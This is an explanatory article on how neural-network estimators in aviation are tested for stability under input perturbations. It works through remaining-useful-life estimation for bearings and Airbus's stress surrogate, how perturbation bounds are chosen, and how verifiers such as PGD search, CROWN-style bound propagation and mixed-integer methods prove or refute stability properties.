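# How learned estimators lose accuracy as input perturbations grow, and how to test them out of distribution

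## What does it mean for a learned estimator to be stable under input perturbations?

A learned estimator is a trained model, nowadays usually a neural network, that estimates a number from measurements, such as the charge left in a battery or the hours a machine part will run before it fails. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs roughly match a set of recorded examples. Later measurements will differ from those examples because sensors are noisy and drift with age, and because machines end up working in conditions that nobody recorded. Where safety depends on the estimate, engineers want to know how much it can change when the input changes slightly, and what happens when the input changes a lot.

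Much of the careful work on the stability of learned estimators comes from aviation, where a regulator must approve a new system before it enters service. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project that tried out formal methods on neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case as a deep-learning estimator of the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment.

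### The bearing estimator

Remaining useful life, or RUL, is the time or number of cycles a component will work before it fails. The network estimates it from condition indicators, which are summary numbers that engineers compute from raw sensor signals. Dykas, Hood and colleagues, for instance, calculated common signal metrics from vibration and acoustic sensors on helicopter drivetrain bearings and used those as indicators. Wear is hard to judge from a single reading, so the network receives a time window, which contains the same indicators at several successive moments. With five indicators and twenty time steps, the network would take in 100 numbers and output one, the RUL estimate.

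Maintenance staff on the ground use the remaining useful life (RUL) estimate to decide when to service a part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that an airline can save a good deal of money by servicing parts when their condition calls for it instead of at fixed intervals. They add that an RUL function could also inform pilots during flight. If the estimate is too low, staff may discard a good bearing, and if it is too high, they may leave a worn one in the aircraft.

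Kirov and Rollini (2024) publicly released trained versions of this estimator in *Benchmark*, along with test data and example properties to check. The verification competition still uses them. The three networks differ in input size and number of filters (small patterns of weights that slide along the data). All three contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

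### Measuring a disturbance

A perturbation is any change to the input, such as sensor noise, a calibration error or deliberate manipulation. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, which engineers need in order to set a limit on it. Suppose a perturbation changes three indicators by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The maximum-change norm (ℓ∞) is the largest of these changes, ignoring sign, which is 0.2. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.

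The choice of norm matters more as more inputs change. If sixteen inputs each shift by 0.2, the maximum-change norm is 0.2 but the Euclidean norm is 0.8. A limit of 0.2 therefore allows much larger perturbations under the maximum-change norm than under the Euclidean norm.

Perturbation sizes are also commonly given as percentages, and a percentage is ambiguous without its base. For an indicator that reads 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, 5% of the reading is 0.1 and 5% of the scale is 0.5. Ladner and colleagues report that in the competition's version of the bearing problem, the perturbation ranges from 5% to 40% and applies to between 2 and 16 of the inputs, while the others stay fixed.

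The largest change that a property allows in the input is the perturbation magnitude, δ. The largest change it tolerates in the output is the output tolerance, ε. With f for the network and x for one recorded input, the local stability property reads:

for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Suppose the network outputs 120 hours for a recorded window, and the requirement sets δ at 0.2 and ε at 10 hours. The property holds at that window if every input within 0.2 of it yields an estimate between 110 and 130 hours.

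Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives nearly the same formula, with strict inequalities. The formula resembles the textbook definition of continuity, but stability is a much stronger requirement because engineers must choose both ε and δ in advance. Continuity requires only that for any ε, however small, some δ keeps the change in output within ε, and that δ may be too small to be useful. Any network built only from the layers in the bearing benchmark is automatically continuous. The admissible bound is the largest δ up to which the estimator must stay within tolerance.

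A check of the property can end in three ways:

- "Verified" means that a proof covers every input within δ.
- "Violated" means that the check has produced a counterexample, a permitted input that moves the output by more than ε.
- "Unknown" means that the method could not decide, or ran out of time.

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists the same three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result doesn't establish whether the network is stable at that point. The network may be stable but the tool too weak to prove it. This remains a concern, since EASA names the scalability of these tools as a problem that ForMuLA left unsolved.

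Widening δ can only make the property harder to satisfy, because every input within 5% of a point is also within 40% of it. For a fixed ε, each data point therefore has a critical radius, which is the largest δ at which the property still holds there. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) sought a quantity of this kind when they used Marabou, a verification tool, to study how far an input to satellite fault-detection networks could shift before the output became unstable.

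### Stable and wrong, accurate and unstable

Stability compares the network's output on a perturbed input with its output on the undisturbed input, so it does not depend on the bearing's true remaining life, y. Accuracy is how close the output is to y. Engineers measure it by the error |f(x) − y|, usually averaged over a test set.

A model can be stable but inaccurate, or accurate but unstable. Suppose a bearing has 100 hours left and the tolerance ε is 10 hours. One network outputs 160 hours for the clean reading and between 157 and 163 for every disturbed reading within δ. It is stable, but its error of about 60 hours could put a failing bearing back in service. Another network outputs 101 hours for the clean reading, but a small disturbance within δ lowers its estimate to 70. It looks excellent on the recorded data even though it is unstable. In the extreme case, a model that outputs 80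 hours for every input is useless, even though no verifier will ever find a counterexample to its stability at any δ.

Checking stability requires only the network and some inputs, whereas checking accuracy also requires records of bearings run to failure, because engineers learn a bearing's true remaining life only after it fails. A verified stability property also covers the worst case within δ, while a low average error can hide a few very large errors.

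Together they give something neither gives alone. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − f(x)|

so a network with an error of 4 hours on the clean input, and a verified tolerance of 10 hours around it, cannot be wrong by more than 14 hours on any input within δ. That bound rests on an assumption which is easy to miss, namely that y stays put. If the disturbance is sensor noise, it does, since a noisy sensor does not wear out a bearing. But suppose the vibration readings have risen because the bearing has cracked. The true remaining life has dropped, and now the estimate ought to move. An estimator that holds steady in that situation is failing at its job.

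The ISO/IEC standard defines sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, alongside stability. In the bearing work, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024)EFormalises a counterpart to sensitivity, monotonicity, as well as stability. Monotonicity concerns a condition indicator that moves steadily in one direction through the time window. In the competition's benchmark, these steady shifts run from 5% to 20%, which overlaps with the range of the stability perturbations. The size of an input change alone therefore does not settle whether it is noise that should have little effect on the estimate or a symptom to which the estimate should respond.

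### Generalisation, stability and robustness

The inputs discussed so far have all been close to recorded data, but aviation engineers also worry about inputs that are far from any recorded example. They use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the set of operating conditions under which the model should work as intended. EASA describes the ODD through operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For a bearing, an ODD might include temperatures from −40 to 120 °C and shaft speeds up to 6,000 revolutions per minute, but only up to 4,000 when the temperature is above 100 °C.

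EASA describes out-of-distribution (OOD) data as coming from a different distribution than the training set. An input can be OOD and still fall inside the ODD. In the example domain, a reading at 130 °C is outside the ODD. A reading at 95 °C is inside it, but is OOD if every training record came from temperate weather and cool running. EASA uses the term novelty for data that fit every parameter listed in the ODD but would fall outside it if one more parameter had been listed. A new type of grease could be such a case if the ODD has no entry for lubricant. Writing a good ODD is hard, and developers had no further guidance on how to do it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center and others, proposes a method.

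*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) separates three questions that engineers at Collins Aerospace ask about a trained model once the ODD is defined. Generalisation concerns new inputs inside the ODD that lie between the training points, such as an ordinary flight by an aircraft that contributed no training data. Stability concerns whether small disturbances around data points can cause large deviations in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD, such as the bearing at 119 °C. Cofer likens these to the abnormal inputs that testers already feed to conventional flight software. Robustness tests may also go past the boundary.

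The vocabulary is not settled, even within aviation. EASA's concept paper uses "robustness" for the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions. This includes both generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, such as OOD inputs and adversarial ones (inputs that someone has altered on purpose to mislead the model). The paper's glossary also has an entry for the stability of the learning *algorithm*, which means that small changes to the training data do not produce a very different model. The wording may change, as EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 03 of the paper out for comment until 12 August 2026.

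Machine-learning researchers mostly call stability "local robustness". For the bearing benchmark, Kirov and Rollini use "stability", while the competition report lists the corresponding property under "robustness". *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) also uses "robustness" to describe how another RUL estimator, for turbine engines, behaves under sensor noise. Kirov and colleagues warn in a footnote that their notion of stability differs from the long-established one in control engineering.

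*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ε for the limit on the input and δ for the limit on the output, the reverse of the usage here. It defines local robustness for classifiers, which output a label, and requires only that the label stay the same. An estimator outputs a number that almost any disturbance will shift slightly, so its stability property needs a tolerance.

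### One point or the whole domain

The stability property above is local: it holds or fails at one recorded input x. A manufacturer would prefer a global property, which covers the whole input domain:

for every pair of inputs x and x′ in the domain with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

A global check differs from a local one only in that x is no longer fixed, but this makes the problem much harder. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, a local check has one unknown input, while a global check has two and requires analysing how two runs of the network relate. Most existing approaches do this by analysing several copies of the network at once.

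To reduce the computation needed to verify the bearing estimator, Kirov and colleagues replaced the global properties with a representative set of local ones, each centred on a point of the test dataset. These local checks can leave much of the domain uncovered. Suppose a single indicator ranges from 0.5 to 3.5, with test points at 1, 2 and 3 and δ at 0.2. The three checks cover 0.8 to 1.2, 1.8 to 2.2 and 2.8 to 3.2, or 40% of the range. The estimate could jump by 50 hours around 1.5 and all three properties would still be verified. With ten such indicators and a test point at every combination of those values (59,049 points), the checks would cover 0.4 to the tenth power of the domain, about 0.01%.

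That figure overstates the practical gap, since the indicators of a real bearing tend to rise and fall together and most combinations never occur. Denser test points would also narrow the gap. The outputs for any two inputs in the same verified region each lie within ε of the output at its centre, so they differ by at most 2ε. If the regions overlapped enough to fill the domain, the local proofs would add up to a global guarantee with twice the tolerance, but nobody has shown that the bearing test set comes close to that coverage. Kirov and colleagues left to future work both empirical evidence that their reduction is sound and any analytical bound on the error it introduces.

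## Where does the bound on admissible perturbations come from?

A verifier will check the stability property for whatever δ and ε an engineer enters, but the result is of little use if δ doesn't match the sensors' real error. For example, a proof at δ = 0.2 doesn't cover sensors that can be off by 0.5, and a counterexample found at δ = 0.5 may rely on an error larger than the sensors ever make. Engineers can take δ from a sensor's specification, measured noise, physical limits or expert judgement. Often they follow convention and reuse the value from earlier papers.

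### From a sensor to a δ

Manufacturers often state accuracy as a share of an instrument's full scale. The battery data in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* came from a tester rated at 75 amperes and 5 volts, with an accuracy printed as "0.1 of full scale", presumably meaning 0.1%. If so, δ is 0.075 amperes for current and 0.005 volts for voltage. When the battery delivers 1 ampere at 4 volts, the current reading may be off by 7.5%, but the voltage reading by only about 0.1%. A δ of 2.5% for both would be too narrow for the current and twenty times too wide for the voltage.

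A percentage has no fixed meaning for some quantities, such as temperature. Five percent of 20 °C is 1 degree, but 20 °C is also 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is nearly 15 degrees.

Condition indicators add another step, because engineers compute them from the raw signal. Suppose a vibration sensor reads 2% too high throughout. The root-mean-square level, a measure of overall vibration, rises by 2%, and the signal's energy, which depends on the square of its amplitude, rises by about 4%. Kurtosis, which measures how spiky the signal is, doesn't change, since it depends only on the signal's shape. The three indicators therefore need different values of δ for the same sensor error.

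If no specification exists, engineers can record a machine's readings while its state is constant and measure their spread. A common bound is three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of a single input's readings if the noise is normally distributed. With 100 independent inputs, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is about 24%, and reducing that chance to 0.3% requires a bound of roughly 4.2 standard deviations.

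The spread may also depend on the reading. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a temperature sensor whose noise differs between high and low temperatures. They also note that a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so a humidity reading of 98% with an error of 5 points has a permitted range of 93% to 100%. Cofer assumes that simple networks have a small number of sensor inputs, each with a stated minimum and maximum, which makes such limits easy to apply.

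Separate values still fit into the stability formula. If δⱼ is the bound for input j, the condition on the input becomes

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δⱼ for every j

This is the maximum-change norm after dividing each input's change by its own bound.

Image research rarely needs this step, because every pixel has the same unit and scale. Researchers commonly set δ at 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its main experiments and reports the same overall trends at 8/255. These values make results comparable between papers, but they have no obvious counterpart for a bearing estimator, whose inputs differ in unit and scale.

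### The Airbus requirement

Engineers at Airbus relied on expert judgement to set the bound for a network that predicts the stress in parts of an aircraft from the external loads on it. The network takes 216 normalised loads and outputs 81 normalised stresses. It is a surrogate, a fast substitute for a slow physics simulation, and could let planners base maintenance on each aircraft's own flight history instead of assuming a similar history for the whole fleet.

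Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, call the requirement the "bow tie" because of its shape on a graph. Each load may change by up to 5% of its own value:

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 0.05 · |xⱼ| for every load j

For every stress i, the permitted change in the output then depends on the original prediction:

- if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, then |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1
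- if |fᵢ(x)| > 10, then |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)|

A predicted stress of 200 may move by up to 10 in either direction, and a predicted stress of 4 by up to 1. If any of the 81 stresses moves further than its limit, the whole test point fails.

The fixed allowance is needed because a purely relative tolerance shrinks with the predicted stress. A 5% tolerance allows a change of 0.2 when the prediction is 4, but only 0.005 when it is 0.1. If the predicted stress were exactly zero, any change would count as a violation, even one too small to affect maintenance.

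The allowed change in output drops sharply where the two zones meet. An output of 10 may move by 1, but an output of 10.2 may move by only 0.51, and the allowance doesn't return to 1 until the output reaches 20. Using whichever is larger, 1 unit or 5%, would remove the dip. On the input side, the bound allows no change to a load recorded as zero, although a real sensor is noisy at zero too.

Ducoffe and colleagues derived the values from safety requirements set by experts on aircraft structures, and they expect experts to refine them. For now, all 81 outputs share the same limits. In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) writes the property more generally, with a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on the output that need not be equally far from the prediction. This would suit a bearing, where overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating. A requirement could let the estimate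 fall by 15 hours but rise by only 5.

The tolerance also has to be measured from some reference value. Airbus uses the network's own output on the undisturbed input. The battery and turbine study uses the true value, and allows estimates within 5% of the actual charge or within 10 cycles of the actual remaining life. This tests accuracy and stability together, so an estimator whose prediction of remaining life is already 12 cycles off fails even when its input is undisturbed.

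### When the true value changes too

Sensor specifications and noise measurements set the minimum size of δ, and real changes in the machine, such as a crack in a bearing, limit how large it can sensibly be.

Suppose the crack doubles the vibration and cuts the remaining life from 120 hours, which the network had estimated correctly, to 30. If δ is wide enough to include the doubled reading and ε is 10 hours, the property requires the network to estimate at least 110 hours, which is at least 80 hours too high. A verifier could prove that the network satisfies this property, but it would then be proving that the network makes a dangerous error.

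The limit follows from the triangle inequality. Let y and y′ be the true values before and after the change, and suppose the network must be accurate to within a at both readings. If it also meets the stability property, then

|y′ − y| ≤ |y′ − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y| ≤ 2a + ε

If the estimator is perfectly accurate, a is zero and the two requirements conflict once the true value changes by more than ε. If a is 5 hours and ε is 10 hours, they conflict once it changes by more than 20 hours. A sensible δ is smaller than any real change in the readings that accompanies a drop in remaining life that large.

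The same limit may affect the Airbus requirement. A surrogate should match its simulation at the changed loads too. If all the loads grow by 5% and stress is proportional to load, the stress also grows by 5%, exactly what the rule for large outputs allows. But suppose the stress in some part is the difference between two loads of 100 each. The predicted stress is zero. If one load rises to 105 while the other falls to 95, the correct stress becomes 10, but the requirement permits a change of only 1, so even a perfect copy of the simulation would fail. How often this happens among the real loads is an open question, but a violation doesn't always mean the network is wrong.

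ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout, and note that this knowledge must come from the developer or from another source such as a simulation. They advise against using a stability property on chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

For a bearing, this knowledge is hard to get. The vibration reading might also have doubled because the sensor's mounting came loose, in which case the true remaining life is still 120 hours. If the input is identical in both cases, no network can estimate the remaining life correctly in both. The pattern of the change across indicators and over time may distinguish the two cases.

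### The shape of a disturbance

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within δ of a point. In the maximum-change norm, every input may move independently of the others. For a window of five indicators and twenty time steps, that means 100 separate changes in any combination. Real sensor faults usually have more structure, as these examples for one indicator show:

| Disturbance | Change over the 20 steps | Inside a ball with δ = 0.2? |
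|---|---|---|
| Noise | A new random change at each step | Yes, if no change exceeds 0.2 |
| Offset, e.g. from poor calibration | The same change at every step | Yes, up to 0.2 |
| Drift, e.g. from an ageing sensor | A change that grows steadily | Yes, if it ends at or below 0.2 |
| Dropout, e.g. from a broken cable | The reading falls to zero | Only if the reading was 0.2 or less |

A proof for the whole ball therefore covers small offsets and drifts. It usually doesn't cover dropout, because dropout is a 100% change and δ is usually smaller. The ball also includes many patterns that no sensor would produce, such as an indicator that jumps up and down at alternate steps while its neighbours do the opposite. Such a counterexample violates the property as written but may never occur in service. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a competition benchmark on electricity networks,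 where the changes to the power loads don't exactly match physical laws.

The battery and turbine study classifies disturbances by whether they affect one input feature or all of them, and one time step or the whole window. Its battery estimator has five features and thirty time steps, so the four cases disturb 1, 30, 5 or 150 numbers. With noise of 2.5% of the mean on one feature, the tool proved that the estimate stayed within tolerance at all 100 time steps tested, but with the same noise on all five features, it couldn't prove this at any of them. According to the study, long-lasting noise on every feature is unlikely in industry, which suggests that the hardest of the four cases is also the least realistic.

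Scher and Trügler replace the ball with a probability distribution of likely disturbances, which engineers build for each application. The distribution can make some errors more probable than others and let related inputs shift together. For an estimator, they ask how likely the output is to move by more than a set threshold. They object to relying on the distance to the nearest counterexample because two points can have the same distance but very different risks, if one has counterexamples in many directions and the other only in a single unlikely direction.

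The method draws random disturbances and counts how many change the output, so it gives an estimate rather than a proof. It also becomes impractical with many inputs. Letting the errors in different inputs vary together changed the estimates in a test on flower measurements, but the results on radar data changed little.

### Disturbances taken from flight

EASA's NADIR project aims to detect faults in air data systems, the probes that measure quantities such as air pressure and the wing's angle to the airflow. It targets faults that affect several probes at once in a consistent way, which a simple comparison between probes can miss. *Robustness Cases* (Goupil, 2026) sets out the tests for the proposed detectors, which may use machine learning or flight-mechanics equations. A detector counts as robust if it raises no alarm when there is no fault.

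The tests fall into two groups, neither of which uses a norm ball. The first is mostly flight-test recordings from unusual conditions, such as flight close to a stall or in air far from the standard atmosphere. In some, engineers also falsify the recorded position of a spoiler, a panel that reduces lift. The second contains simulated manoeuvres, including holding the control stick fully back for ten seconds. There is also a long, steady cruise to check that a detector doesn't slowly diverge.

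The wind tests are the clearest example of where a magnitude can come from. Goupil adapts three horizontal wind changes from certification guidance for large aeroplanes, which is based on worldwide weather extremes: 90 knots in 190 seconds, 125 knots in 380 seconds and 180 knots in 760 seconds. The largest change is also the most gradual, at about 0.24 knots per second compared with 0.47 for the smallest. A norm that measures only the size of a change would not capture that difference. The simulator also runs gusts of 10 and 30 knots and four wind profiles reconstructed from real flights, including one flight on which cabin crew were injured.

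These disturbances can be very large without reaching the limit described above. The correct answer is "no fault" in every case, however strong the wind, so a test that requires the output to stay the same never requires a wrong answer. The weakness is that, as Goupil acknowledges, there are too many possible combinations of aircraft configuration, flight condition and manoeuvre to test them all.

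### Are the bounds arbitrary?

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that, as far as they know, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. Competition benchmarks partly support this. The designers of the electricity benchmark adjusted both δ and the output threshold based on how easily a standard attack could find a counterexample. This makes for a good contest between verifiers, but it isn't based on how much the power loads vary. The bearing benchmark's range of 5% to 40% isn't tied to any sensor either.

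Gerlach and colleagues propose choosing δ by algorithm. They train a simple model, then search for the perturbation size at which attacks cut its accuracy by a tenth. The procedure is repeatable, but it derives the bound from a model's weaknesses instead of from the conditions in which the model is used. If every model received its own δ, fragile models would get easier tests than sturdy ones, and every model would lose a tenth of its accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues avoid this by applying the baseline model's δ to every method they compare. Even so, on the larger or more complex datasets, baselines with deeper decision trees tended to give a smaller δ for the same data.

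Another answer is to report results at many perturbation magnitudes instead of a pass or fail at one. The ISO/IEC standard allows a stability property to take an open form, in which the goal is to find the largest stable domain rather than to check whether the output stays within a threshold. Repeating this at many test points gives a curve that shows, for each δ, the share of points at which the property still holds. An airline whose sensors are accurate to 2% can read the curve at 2%, and one with less accurate sensors can read it at a larger δ.

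A curve shows how the result depends on δ, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance, the norm and which inputs may change. Curves can also cross. Suppose one network is stable at 95% of test points when δ is 2% and at 40% when δ is 10%, while another is stable at 90% and 70%. The first is better with good sensors and the second with poor ones, so choosing between them requires the sensor data that a conventional bound leaves out. A regulator also needs a threshold to approve or reject a system. At Airbus, structures experts supplied one, and when counterexamples turned up for as many as 45% of the test points, Ducoffe and colleagues suggested investigating looser limits. Engineers who loosen a requirement after a network has failed it need a physical reason for the new values. Without one, the objection that the bounds are arbitrary fully applies.

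## How does a verifier check a property, and why does it sometimes answer "unknown"?

Once engineers have chosen δ and ε, they give the network and the property to a verifier. There are infinitely many permitted inputs, so verifiers can't try them all and instead rely on three kinds of method. A search for a counterexample can only refute the property, bound propagation can only prove it, and a complete method can do either, given enough time.

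A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show how they work. Let x be the change in an indicator from its recorded value, so that x = 0 is the undisturbed input:

A = ReLU(x + 1)
B = ReLU(x)
C = ReLU(x − 1)
estimate = 100 + 10A − 20B + 10C hours

At x = 0, A is 1 and the other two neurons are 0, so the estimate is 110 hours. It falls steadily to 100 hours at x = 1 and x = −1, and stays at 100 beyond them. The estimate never moves by more than 10 hours, so with a tolerance of 12 hours the stability property holds at every δ. A verifier has to establish this from the weights alone.

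### Searching for a counterexample

The check that needs the least computation is to try some permitted inputs and see how far the estimate moves. If the tolerance were 8 hours, a single trial at x = 1 would show that the property fails, since the estimate drops by 10. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

Random trials become inefficient as the number of inputs grows. Airbus used to check stability this way, and Ducoffe and colleagues describe the approach as partial and computationally demanding. Their stress-predicting network has 216 inputs, so even if each input is set only to the top or bottom of its range, there are 2²¹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁶⁵.

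A gradient search is more efficient. The gradient is a list of how quickly the output rises as each input rises. The search moves every input a small step in the direction that pushes the output further from its original value. It puts any input that leaves its permitted range back at the edge, then repeats the process. The usual version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even when the search is increasing the output. Airbus used 20 steps and targeted each of the network's 81 outputs in turn.

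A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search may have missed one. A search that follows gradients can stop at a local maximum, and it has no direction to follow where the output is flat, because the gradients vanish there. The 2026 verification competition included 60 problems, some with counterexamples that the designers deliberately made hard for projected gradient descent (PGD) to find. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that searches with PGD, found none.

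One competitor, SobolBox, reports a property as verified when its search for the highest and lowest outputs finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, compared with five for the tool with the next-highest count.

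A counterexample can also be doubtful if it violates the property by a very small margin. Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated the property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. In 2026 the organisers re-ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. This makes the verdict repeatable, but borderline cases still depend on that environment.

### Propagating bounds

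Bound propagation passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed, though these limits may be wider than the output's true range. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the underlying principle that if a simple shape contains every output the network can produce, and the whole shape satisfies the property, then the network does too.

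The simplest version uses intervals. At δ = 1, A lies between 0 and 2, B lies between 0 and 1, and C is 0. The lowest estimate these intervals allow combines the smallest A with the largest B, which gives 100 + 0 − 20 = 80 hours. The highest is 120. A drop from 110 to 80 would exceed the tolerance, so the interval method can't prove the property.

No input produces that 80, because A is 0 only at x = −1 and B is 1 only at x = +1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

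Linear bounds keep that information by expressing each neuron's limits as a formula in x. At δ = 1, the input to A is never negative, so A is exactly x + 1, and C is exactly 0. The estimate becomes 110 + 10x − 20B. Only B is awkward, because its input can be negative or positive. A straight line that never lies below B on this range is (x + 1)/2. Substituting it gives

estimate ≥ 110 + 10x − 10(x + 1) = 100

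The x terms cancel, and the bound is exact. Using x/2 as a lower line for B gives an upper limit of 110 in the same way. CROWN and the equivalent method DeepPoly work like this on networks with many neurons and layers.

The result depends on which lower line the method picks. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below B. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper limit of 120 hours instead of 110. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. With the best slopes, the methods compare as follows:

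| δ | True range (hours) | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 106 to 110 | 98 to 114, verified | 106 to 110, verified |
| 1 | 100 to 110 | 80 to 120, unknown | 100 to 110, verified |
| 2 | 100 to 110 | 60 to 140, unknown | 90 to 120, unknown |

Interval bounds can prove the property up to δ = 0.4, and linear bounds can prove it up to δ = 1.2. Above 1.2, neither method can decide whether the property holds, although the network is just as stable as before.

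### Why the bounds loosen

Linear bounds lose precision at ReLU neurons whose input range spans zero. The graph of ReLU is flat at zero for negative inputs and rises at 45 degrees for positive ones. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the graph over that range is a straight line and a linear bound is exact. If the range spans zero, the method has to replace the bent line with a region that contains it. The smallest such convex region is a triangle.

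For an input range of [−1, 1], the corners of the triangle are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At an input of 0, the triangle's top edge is at 0.5 but the neuron's real output is 0, so the method must allow for an output that is 0.5 too high. For a range of [−2, 2], the corners are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the top edge is at 1 when the input is 0. Doubling the range doubles the largest possible error and quadruples the triangle's area, from 0.5 to 2.

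For a range from l to u that spans zero, the largest gap between the top edge and the true output is

u · |l| / (u + |l|)

A larger δ also gives more neurons input ranges that span the bend at zero. In the example, only B's range spans zero at δ = 1, but all three neurons' ranges do at δ = 2. In a network with several layers, the errors accumulate because loose bounds on one layer widen the input ranges of the next and make its triangles larger.

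Star sets, which the battery and turbine study used, describe a region by a list of linear inequalities. An approximate star set keeps all three sides of each triangle, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line at a time. Keeping all three sides can give tighter bounds, but tools generally have to solve optimisation problems to compute them. In the example, the range at δ = 2 is 90 to 120 hours with either method.

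A bound outside the tolerance, such as the limit of 90, isn't a counterexample. The triangles allow an estimate of 90 at x = 0 if B is 1, but x = 0 is the undisturbed input, where B is actually 0 and the estimate is 110. For this reason, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negative result from a simplified model needs checking against the actual system. In their terms, bound propagation is sound, because everything it proves is true, but incomplete, because it can't prove everything that is true.

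### Deciding every case

Complete methods get rid of the triangles by treating the two sides of each bend separately. One approach writes the network as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z, output y and an input range from l to u, a standard formulation adds a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

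These constraints force y to equal z when s is 1 and to equal 0 when s is 0. If s could also take values in between, the constraints would describe exactly the triangle. The solver then looks for an input that breaks the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property is proved.

Branch and bound divides the problem instead. At δ = 2, a tool could split the example into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. For x ≥ 0, A is exactly x + 1 and B is exactly x, so only C still needs a triangle. For x ≤ 0, B and C are exactly 0, so only A needs a triangle. The linear bounds are then 100 to 110 hours in both halves, which proves the property that the linear bounds could not prove without the split.

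Tools can split either the range of an input or the two sides of a neuron. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Each neuron split can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons whose input ranges span zero can produce up to about a million cases, and 40 can produce about a trillion. Tools usually examine far fewer because they discard a case as soon as its bounds settle it. Widening δ makes the work harder because it loosens the bounds and adds neurons to split.

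Probably no method can avoid this growth for every network, because verifying such properties is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

Exact verification of a ReLU network can be hard even when its weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that, for some starting networks with a single hidden layer, exact verification stays hard on average after a little random noise is added to the weights. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

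### The Airbus pipeline

Airbus combined all three methods to check the requirement on its stress-predicting network, which has two hidden layers. Ducoffe and colleagues ran the checks at 1,000 test points that represent the network's operating domain. They first used PGD to look for counterexamples, then applied CROWN to the remaining points, and passed any still undecided to a complete method based on mixed-integer programming. The paper's related-work section swaps the labels "complete" and "incomplete", but its method section uses them correctly.

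Detailed figures are available for two versions of the network, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500:

| Step | 2-epoch network | 500-epoch network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD search | 442 points refuted, 10.7 s | 448 points refuted, 11.5 s |
| CROWN | 554 of the other 558 proved, 1.96 s | 529 of the other 552 proved, 1.9 s |
| Complete method | last 4 proved, 3.91 s | last 23 proved, 307 s |
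| Whole pipeline | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Complete method alone, all 1,000 points | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The pipeline settled every point within the 300-second time limit. It was about 16 times as fast as the complete method alone on the 2-epoch network, but only 3.4 times as fast on the 500-epoch network. The smaller gain is more relevant in practice, because nobody would deploy a network trained for only two epochs. On the 500-epoch network, the complete method settled 2% of the points, at about 13 seconds each, and took 96% of the pipeline's time.

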